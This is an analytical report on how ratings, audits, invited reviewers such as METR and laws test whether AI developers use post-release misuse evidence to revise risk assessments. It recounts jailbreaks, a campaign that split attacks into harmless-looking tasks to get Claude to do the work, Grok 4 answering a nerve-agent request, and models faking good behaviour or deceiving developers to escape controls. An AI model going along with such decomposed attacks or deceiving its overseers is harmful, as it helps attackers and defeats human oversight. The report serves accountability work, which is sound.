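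The ratings' agreement about the most advanced risks calls for the same caution. On AI Lab Watch, no company scores above 8% for preventing scheming. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that none gets more than a C- for existential safety. Its panel counted Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments among the constructive attempts in that domain but judged such efforts "entirely inadequate". These results support each other to some extent, but they are not fully independent, because the panel's evidence for that domain included Stein-Perlman's research list.

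However, assessors who share evidence don't always rank developers the same way. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which also uses SaferAI's criteria, gave Meta 33% and Google DeepMind 17% for risk identification. The index that used this sheet still placed Google DeepMind well above Meta overall. Its reviewers had other evidence, which evidently mattered more to the final result. Their agreement with SaferAI that Anthropic comes first is therefore stronger evidence for that ranking than a repetition of SaferAI's scores would be.

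### When different rankings contradict each other

Two rankings contradict each other only if they measure the same thing over the same period. SaferAI's scores imply that Meta wrote a clearer promise to look for new risks than Google DeepMind did, while AI Lab Watch's scores imply that Google DeepMind had published more evidence of testing and safety research than Meta had. Both can be true, and someone deciding whether to trust Meta's promise would want to know both. Stelling and colleagues similarly describe the assessments as complementary.

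One could excuse any disagreement between assessors, even one caused by a scoring mistake, by saying that they measured different things. That explanation works for Meta and Google DeepMind because the category scores show where the difference comes from. Without those scores, readers would have to take it on trust.

The assessors come closer to a real conflict on information sharing, because both consider whether companies tell others about incidents and risks. In July 2025, Stein-Perlman gave xAI 28% in this category and Meta 0%. The Summer 2026 index reverses the order, with a D+ for Meta and a D for xAI. But Meta may have overtaken xAI in the year between the two assessments. Meta promised in April 2026 to update its preparedness reports after major incidents, and xAI didn't answer the institute's latest survey.

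## How much can public documents show about what happens inside a developer?

Readers can often confirm from public documents that a developer found a problem and announced a fix, but they can rarely tell how the finding moved through the company or whether anyone revised an estimate of catastrophic risk because of it. How much they can learn depends mainly on whether the developer publishes a rating for that kind of risk.

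### Underrating and overrating

A rater who relies on documents can underrate a developer that leaves some of its practices out of them, or overrate one that doesn't do everything it describes. For example, a company could copy Meta's passage on new risks and get the same 63% as Meta without ever holding a workshop.

Both assessors with current methods acknowledge this. Stelling and colleagues write that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell which error they are making. The Future of Life Institute explains that companies control what they disclose, so it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It chose indicators where public evidence shows real differences between companies. This leaves out some important practices, such as how much a company spends to protect its model weights, and the institute accepts that it may undervalue safety culture.

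In response to the charge that SaferAI's ratings underrate developers, Stelling and colleagues say they built their criteria around practices that developers ought to document publicly. A detailed commitment may expose a company to legal liability, but they regard this as part of the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide.

This reply is a good defence of scoring promises. If a company won't tell the public what evidence would make it reconsider a release, the public can't hold it to anything, however careful its staff are. But on this view a low score mainly shows weak public accountability, and the company's practice could be better than its score. The reply is also less convincing for the middle of the feedback loop, where publishing details could expose an investigation or help attackers.

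A public description of a feedback loop, or the lack of one, is useful evidence about whether a developer runs a good loop, but it is far from proof. Suppose half of all developers run a good loop, and 80% of them describe it publicly, as do 40% of the others. A reader who finds a description should raise the probability of a good loop from 50% to 67%, and a reader who finds none should lower it to 25%.

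### Grok 4

xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 is SaferAI's example of overrating. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that the model came out with no system card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested it for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, a competitor, asked whether xAI had run the tests properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. Outsiders had no way to find out.

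Stelling and colleagues treat this as a broken commitment to share evaluation results, but the wording in force at the time was looser. In its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)*, published in February 2025, xAI said it "may publish" several kinds of information, including benchmark results for "relevant audiences" when it released major models. It also expected the draft to apply only to models "not currently in development", so if work on Grok 4 had already begun by then, the draft didn't cover it. The thresholds that xAI later dropped were placeholders, such as "X%" for the Cybench hacking tasks, with 30% given as an example.

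xAI also made clearer promises. It planned to update the draft within three months but took six. It had also signed the Seoul commitments, which, as Nolan points out, include being open about a model's capabilities and risk assessment results. A rater could therefore have overrated xAI in two ways, by reading a loose statement as a promise and by assuming xAI would keep it.

Even a late document can reveal a lot about a release. On 20 August, xAI published its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) and its first model card. In AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Stein-Perlman notes that xAI now reported strong biological and chemical capabilities in Grok 4, so safety depended on the safeguards. He adds that the model had no meaningful safeguards when xAI released it in July. If he is right, the public had weeks of nearly unrestricted access to capabilities that xAI itself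 considered dangerous.

xAI claimed in the card that Grok 4 answered at most about 1% of harmful queries. After the card appeared, Stein-Perlman found that the model still complied with a direct request for instructions for making sarin, a nerve agent. Soon afterwards it refused. He couldn't reconcile xAI's figures with what he had seen, and suggested that its test questions might have been unrealistic.

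In the earlier version of their paper, Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75% for its commitment to disclose risk assessments, the same score as OpenAI. They were scoring xAI's August framework, so the card missing in July didn't lower the score. xAI has since come closer to deserving that score. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers tests under the framework for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

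### What outsiders can see of each step

Detection (step 1) is the easiest step to observe because developers publish reports on the misuse they find. Anthropic, for example, analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. In a summary of the work, the company says it also banned other accounts but included only those with enough detail to study.

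This is strong evidence that Anthropic looks for misuse, but it doesn't show what share of misuse the company catches. A developer that caught 800 of 1,000 attackers could publish the same report as one that caught 800 of 100,000. Outsiders can partly make up for this missing information by attacking a model themselves, as Stein-Perlman did with Grok.

Analysis (step 2) is visible when a developer identifies the assumption that a finding contradicts. Anthropic did this with the 832 accounts when it concluded that technical skill no longer separates the most dangerous attackers from the rest, because AI can now link many parts of an attack together. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques each and the most skilled about 20. Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the other components of risk. Any risk model that assumes unskilled attackers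 are harmless would need correcting.

Outsiders usually can't see the handover to whoever owns the risk assessment (step 3). Anthropic discloses that its Threat Intelligence team works within its Safeguards organisation, but this shows only that a route could exist. If a later risk assessment cites a finding, somebody must have passed it on, but if it doesn't, outsiders can't tell whether the finding got lost or the risk owner considered it and decided that nothing needed to change. Otherwise, they learn about handovers mainly when they go wrong and the press or a court obtains the details, as happened with OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

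Outsiders can see some revisions (step 4) by comparing successive documents or by testing a model before and after a change. The best public example is in the chapter on known chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). A highly effective universal jailbreak is one that works across a whole field of dangerous questions with little loss of quality. In an earlier report, Anthropic had predicted that such a jailbreak would be publicly known, and so available to attackers, on at most one day in every five to ten.

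The February report compares that prediction with experience. Anthropic knew of no such jailbreak becoming public in more than six months, but hackers in its bounty programme and other outside testers had found some privately, and fixing those had taken longer than the company had hoped. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible" and promised to return to the repair times in its next report. Readers can follow the reasoning from the old assumption through the new evidence to the judgement, and they can check the next report for the repair times.

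Disclosure (step 5) is public by definition, but developers can change a document without announcing it. In the first version of its Grok 4 card, xAI credited the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with testing the model. AI Lab Watch reports that within two days xAI had removed the institute's name but kept the claim that third-party testing showed limited cyber capabilities. The card still gave 20 August as the date of its last update, so only someone who had saved the first version could have noticed the change. Outsiders normally can't see a developer's internal record of risks and decisions at all.

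### Tracing the espionage campaign

The spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 is a good test of what public documents can show, because the company published so much about it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms. As in the ransomware example, their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded before the sustained activity exposed the attackers.

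Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation. It then improved its classifiers, the automated filters for dangerous requests, and started work on early detection of autonomous attacks. Both are safeguard changes, which are part of step 4. The Future of Life Institute's grading sheet doesn't record them, so a reviewer who relied on the sheet could have underrated Anthropic's response.

Anthropic had predicted that models would become better at such attacks, but it was surprised by how quickly they had done so at scale. The next question is whether this evidence led Anthropic to raise any estimate of catastrophic risk.

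Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, published about three months after the disclosure, has no rating that the campaign could have changed. The company rates four threats: sabotage by AI models, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and new ones. It says it focuses on a few risks that combine high potential damage with high likelihood, and gives extra weight to those that offer little warning. It also suggests that AI-assisted defences might outweigh AI-assisted attacks in cybersecurity, but finds this hard to imagine for biological weapons.

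The next Risk Report, from August, still had no chapter, rating or threshold for cyberattacks, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Yet the same analysis says cyber was the biggest cause of changes in the report. Evidence about cyberattacks was evidently reaching the people who wrote the report, even though they had no cyber rating to revise.

Framework revisions are less informative. Anthropic's notes on its April 2026 versions mainly cover research goals, data retention and who can request an outside review of a Risk Report. The closest thing to a risk judgement that refers to the campaign is in the study of the 832 accounts, where Anthropic introduced a score from 0 to 100 for how worrying a case of misuse is. The score combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the harm, and jc-aiwiki reports that Anthropic applied it to this campaign.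 But the score doesn't measure whether an attack would succeed, so it isn't an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

The public record therefore contains changed safeguards and a new way to score misuse, but no catastrophic risk rating that Anthropic changed because of the campaign. However, Anthropic wrote that the attack pattern had informed its "cyber harm policy frameworks", and it handles some legal requirements in documents separate from its Risk Reports. Those frameworks or documents could contain a revised estimate.

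The same problem arises for influence operations. Several developers left harmful manipulation out of their frameworks when SaferAI scored them, and most didn't explain why. Such a developer could expose a large propaganda campaign, ban every account involved and publish an excellent report, but its framework would still have no manipulation threshold to reconsider.

### Eleven months without filters

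Readers can trace another Anthropic disclosure, about a failed safeguard rather than a known attack, through to a changed rating. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that contractor traffic had gone without the company's biological weapons filters for eleven months. Most press coverage led with the misalignment rating instead.

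Anthropic raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding the gap. According to rud.is, the change was retroactive and the rating didn't rise above "low". Whoever wrote that chapter must have heard about the gap, so step 3 worked at least once. Anthropic had little to gain from publishing a worse rating, so the revision is more credible than a new promise would be.

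The gap was probably open when Anthropic published its February report. The company launched its upgraded filters in May 2025, so an eleven-month gap would have lasted until at least April 2026. In February, Anthropic described regular tests of whether the filters blocked the same content on its own platform and on two cloud services. Those tests didn't reveal the problem in time for that report.

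This is a more awkward kind of overrating than the Grok 4 case. Anthropic seems to have believed what it wrote in February, and even the most careful outside reader would have had no reason to doubt it. A rater who gave full marks for those cross-platform tests would have credited a real practice that had missed a large gap.

Both cases came from Anthropic within a year, and both led to action. Outsiders can see a changed risk judgement in only one of them, because Anthropic regularly publishes a risk rating for biological weapons but has none for cyberattacks. A developer can make its feedback loop much easier to check by committing in advance to rate a risk at fixed intervals.

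### Vague wording, weak practices and justified secrecy

A score can depend heavily on how the scorer reads an ambiguous phrase, such as Anthropic's "cyber harm policy frameworks." The phrase might mean the thresholds at which the company restricts a model, which would be a clear case of step 4, or it might equally mean the rules about what users may do. SaferAI's internal reviews help keep its scores consistent, but reviewers can agree on a reading and still be wrong about what the company meant.

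A clearly worded policy may still describe a poor practice. In its August 2025 framework, xAI set its limit for loss-of-control risk using MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. xAI would accept a model that was dishonest less than half the time on this test.

That limit is public, numerical and easy to check, which is what raters usually ask for. Stein-Perlman argues that it has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, partly because a model that was faking good behaviour could pass. In the earlier version of SaferAI's paper, xAI scores 21% for risk analysis and evaluation, the same as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three scores are low, but the companies' thresholds seem unlikely to be equally good at identifying a dangerous model.

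Developers also have good reasons to keep some things secret. Anthropic redacted parts of its February report for public safety, including a whole section on safeguards and one of the ways an attacker might get help from its models. It also redacted an entry in its list of changes to safeguards since 2025. Readers know this change happened but can't tell what it was, why it was made or whether it made the safeguards stronger.

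Attackers could exploit a precise account of how a company detects them, so a rater shouldn't treat every redaction as evasion. But a company could also use redactions to hide an embarrassing change. Reviewers with access to non-public material can check more, as METR did for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. A developer could also disclose when it made a secret change, the general reason, and whether the change tightened or loosened a safeguard, without helping an attacker much.

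### Do ratings change what developers do?

SaferAI hopes its ratings will improve practice as well as measure it. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or their relations with regulators. But a company might choose the easiest way to raise its score, which is to rewrite its framework.

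This would make frameworks less informative over time. In the earlier numerical example, 40% of developers without a good loop described one anyway. If ratings pushed that share to 70%, a published description would raise the probability of a good loop from 50% to only 53%, instead of 67%. Average scores would rise even though no developer had improved its practice.

Stronger wording can still change what a company does, even if the company adopted it to raise its score. Once a promise is public, employees can point to it when a manager wants to skip a test, and a regulator may be able to enforce it.

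There is little evidence that ratings have had either effect. The best candidate seems to be xAI, which published its final framework and first model card within weeks of poor ratings in July 2025. But it had been planning a new framework since February, and it was facing bad press and public criticism from other companies' researchers. Any of these could explain the timing.

The law is a better explanation for xAI's later revisions. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December, opens with a statement that it complies with California's transparency law for frontier AI. The version from the following June, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), uses terms from the EU's code of practice. The Future of Life Institute also notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

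Some developers, however, have disclosed or promised less despite being rated. xAI stopped answering the institute's survey, Google DeepMind shortened its monitoring promises two months after SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, and four leading companies weakened their pledges to pause. The ratings might have prevented larger cutbacks, but nobody can observe what these companies would have done without them.

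SaferAI has most clearly influenced G42's framework, which it helped write. That shows a developer accepting an assessor's advice, not responding to a bad score. No developer appears to have publicly credited a rating for a change to its framework.

A better test of a rating's influence would be whether developers adopt recommendations that no law requires. In July 2026, for instance, the institute urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. If OpenAI did so and explained why, that would give outsiders much better evidence than a framework that grew longer just before a legal deadline.

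## What can audits, regulators and inside reviewers establish that ratings cannot?

Reviewers with inside access can compare what a developer knows with what it publishes, and at Anthropic they have found a difference. Regulators can require a developer to report some incidents and, in the EU, to update its risk assessment when evidence undermines it. Both can therefore learn what happens between collecting evidence and making a risk decision, which public documents rarely show. But the main published reviews are about research speed and misaligned models, and regulators keep most of what they receive confidential.

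| Route | Access | Scope | Independence | What the public sees | Steps it can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited reviewers | Internal data, private reports and staff | One kind of risk at a time | The developer grants access and can redact | The reviewers' conclusions and part of their evidence | 2 to 5 |
| Audits of procedure | Records of what staff did | The developer's own commitments | The developer hires the auditor | Whatever the developer releases | 3 and 5 |
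| Legally required reports | What the developer submits | Incidents and documents defined by law | The regulator is independent but relies on the developer's account | Summaries, if anything | 1 and 5, plus 4 in the EU |
| Compelled documents | Any records the demand covers | A suspected breach of the law | The developer can't choose the investigator | Usually nothing unless a case follows | All five, for particular incidents |

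### What METR saw at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the investigation took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

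In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this figure and wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

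Outsiders could not have done this analysis from released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models are compatible with a single jump in ability and no lasting change in pace, but that the unreleased models make this explanation hard to sustain. METR's main benchmark estimate, which includes the unreleased models, is 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, as Bot Mutiny notes, so access to the unreleased models did not settle the question.

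METR also had the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, so it could check the public wording against the company's own view. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

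METR judged that the August report understated the acceleration. The numerical difference is small, but Anthropic also had to judge in that report whether its models had crossed an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A rater with only the public report could not have known how close to the threshold Anthropic thought its models were.

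On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The statement appeared in its amended S-1, a filing US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic based it on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR's work may have influenced the decision. But Anthropic's own estimates had also been rising, and in September it had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz.

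In May, METR's review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report found problems with part of the section's evidence, a survey of how staff used the model. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, which would make the review a source of evidence in step 4.

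### Deeper access, more redactions

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose where they depended on redacted material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", a phrase Brinsa quotes.

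METR's lighter reviews had fewer redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, did have redactions, but they left out nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise.

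A light review can therefore be easier for readers to check, but a deep one is more likely to find something the developer left out. The November assessment would have been much less useful if METR had agreed to see only material it could publish.

### Research speed is not misuse

METR's assessment covers evidence from models in use, since Anthropic's staff were using them to do research. But it has little bearing on how Anthropic handles jailbreaks, spying campaigns or banned accounts. The people who measure research speed may work closely with those who write the Risk Report, while the abuse team could be several steps removed, so good communication with one team is weak evidence about communication with the other.

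METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications since 2023, includes reviews of sabotage, misalignment and automated research, but none of how a developer uses misuse reports to revise its risk assessments. The closest work is on detection. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published a similar exercise at OpenAI, with similar results. These exercises directly test a version of step 1, which no rating can do.

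The same kind of access could answer most of the open questions about misuse. METR used internal dates, such as the day most employees got access to a model, to place unreleased models on a timeline. A reviewer of misuse could compare when analysts finished investigating a campaign with when the risk owner heard about it, then read the versions of the assessment from before and after.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. SecureBio may be better placed than METR to investigate whether reports of biological misuse lead to new risk estimates.

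### What an audit of procedure can miss

Anthropic and G42 have both promised audits, and SaferAI gives credit for such promises. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy committed the company to a third-party review about once a year. The review would cover whether Anthropic had followed the policy's main procedural commitments, and explicitly not substantive outcomes. G42 promises annual external audits of its compliance with its framework.

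Neither company appears to have published an auditor's findings, so outsiders can't tell what an auditor examined or whether the audits happened on schedule. METR's reviews of the Risk Reports don't provide this information, because they assess Anthropic's arguments about risk rather than its compliance with its procedures.

An audit of procedure would still be useful because it could establish that incident reports exist, that staff completed them on time, and that the right executive received them. A rating can almost never establish these facts about step 3.

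But a developer could pass such an audit without changing any of its conclusions. In the ransomware example, suppose the abuse team sends its report to the executive, who signs it, records the filter's new 40% success rate and leaves the yearly risk estimate at 0.2%. Every required document would exist, and an auditor would notice the problem only by asking whether 0.2% was still credible, which is a question about substance.

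With the February Risk Report, for example, a procedural auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic had surveyed its staff and reported the results. But a reviewer had to examine the answers to find that one was miscounted, and to judge that the survey was poor evidence even apart from that error.

To check whether a developer uses post-deployment evidence in its risk decisions, an auditor should start with a sample of past findings and trace each one to a decision. The auditor would also need enough expertise to challenge that decision, including a decision to change nothing.

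### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out the most detailed duties on learning from deployed models. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply directly to large developers, defined by the computing power used to train their models and by annual revenue above $500 million. RAISE, as amended, follows SB 53 closely.

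| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | AI Act duties since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | Due on 1 January 2027 |
| Monitoring after release | Required | No general duty | No general duty |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
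| Framework updates | Yearly assessment, with a changelog | Yearly review, with reasons for material changes published within 30 days | Similar to California |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who receives incident reports | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

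Under the EU code, a developer must gather information after release to help judge whether the model's risks are still acceptable. Suggested methods include user feedback, bug bounties, incident forms and watching public forums for patterns of misuse. The developer must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model to support this work.

The code connects monitoring to the risk assessment. Before release, a developer sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the developer considers the model's risks acceptable. If the developer later has reasonable grounds to believe this justification has been materially undermined, it must update the report. The code's examples of possible triggers include serious incidents and near misses. For its most capable models, the developer must generally update the report at least every six months. Each update includes a changelog and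 goes to the AI Office within five business days.

This comes closer to requiring steps 4 and 5 than any of SaferAI's criteria do. In the ransomware example, the fall in the filter's success rate from 95% to 40% would probably trigger an update, even though nobody had yet been attacked. The main weakness is that the developer is the first to judge whether its justification still holds. The AI Office can ask questions, but it may not know which finding to ask about.

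The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on what happened. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The report has to cover the chain of events and, where known, the root cause. It should also include any related patterns found during monitoring, such as near misses. These reports could give the AI Office a good view of steps 1 and 2 for the most harmful cases.

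California defines a critical safety incident much more narrowly. The definition covers deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

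The ransomware trick wouldn't meet this definition, because it caused no harm before the abuse team found it. The spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 and the Tumbler Ridge shooting probably wouldn't meet it either. A developer could therefore comply with California's reporting rule without reporting most of the evidence that should change its risk models.

SB 53 is more useful for changes to frameworks. A large developer must describe how it revisits its framework, including any criteria that trigger an update, and must follow what it has written. Google DeepMind shortened its monitoring promises in September 2025 without a public explanation. If it made a material change of that kind now, it would have to publish a justification within 30 days. The law also requires a developer to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from internal use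 of its models.

The public will see little of the incident reporting. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and its emergency office will publish anonymised summaries once a year from 2027. EU signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only when necessary to assess or reduce risk. Under these laws, a regulator may be able to judge whether developers feed post-deployment evidence back into risk decisions even when no one else can.

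### When a regulator demands documents

A regulator can demand evidence that a developer hasn't volunteered. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

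Such a demand can cover emails, drafts and meeting notes, which are the best evidence about step 3. If an abuse team warned an executive in June and the company was still describing its safeguards as effective in September, the documents would show both. Witnesses could explain why the estimate stayed the same.

The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, though, and a poor risk model isn't necessarily either. An investigation of this kind starts after something has gone wrong, covers a few incidents and may end without a public finding. It can check a specific suspicion but could hardly serve as a regular test of the feedback loop. Congress can also compel disclosure, and Mowshowitz supports a subpoena for METR's full report and whatever else Anthropic knows about its rate of progress.

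### Records that an outsider could check

Ajeya Cotra of METR is sceptical of plans to audit safety claims at this stage. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather see developers and outside investigators produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible.

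For misuse, developers could do much of this with a dated change log that links each class of finding to its effect on a risk model. A short public entry could correspond to a fuller private record, available to an auditor or regulator. For the ransomware example, the two might look like this:

| | Public log | Private record |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Users split harmful cyber requests across conversations | The accounts, prompts and analysts' tests |
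| Timing | Found and reviewed in the third month after release | The date of each message and decision |
| Assumption affected | How often the filter stops ransomware requests | Success rate fell from 95% to 40% |
| Risk judgement | Cyber misuse estimate raised | From 0.2% to 2.4% a year |
| Response | Filter replaced and some features restricted | The new filter's design and test results |

The developer could publish the entry after fixing the weakness, so that attackers learn little from it. The log should also include findings that led to no change, with a short reason for each.

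A developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of each private record, which is a short code computed from the file. The hash wouldn't reveal the record's contents, but it would no longer match if anyone edited the file. An auditor could then confirm a year later that the developer had not rewritten the record to look better.

An auditor could check a random sample instead of reading every record. If 20% of important findings never reached a risk owner, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 99% of the time (1 − 0.8²⁰). The sample should come from the abuse team's own case files, because a developer could leave awkward findings out of the log.

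Anthropic already does part of this. Its August Risk Report begins with the changes to its policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A log of the kind described here would also record the evidence that prompted each change.

### Confidentiality, cost and independence

Developers can object that giving reviewers inside access puts secrets at risk. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa, but argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster. Attackers can also target reviewers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

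These are good reasons to limit what reviewers publish, but they apply less to a log of misuse. A rival training a model would gain little from learning that a developer raised its estimate of cyber misuse in June. Reviewers can also check whether a developer is redacting too much. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the unredacted text, and METR assessed the redactions as well as the report's argument.

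Cost is a smaller problem for the largest companies. Two and a half people for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work. A review of one subject on that scale at each of the twelve developers that SaferAI scores would take about six person-years. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, so money is available, but people with the right skills may be scarcer. Small developers would find the staff time harder to spare, which SB 53 and RAISE partly address by placing their heaviest duties on companies with large revenues.

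The hardest objection concerns independence, because a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used the company's models for free in the work. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic could still decline individual requests for data, and it kept the right to redact. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic retains this right over certain sensitive findings under the newer arrangement.

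METR's record is somewhat reassuring, since it said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate in May and that its August report understated the acceleration. Cotra proposes publishing methods and evidence so that other scientists can recognise an overly friendly evaluator. That works less well when the developer has redacted most of the important evidence, as Anthropic did in November. A legal right of access would protect reviewers better than goodwill, because a developer could not withdraw access after a critical report.
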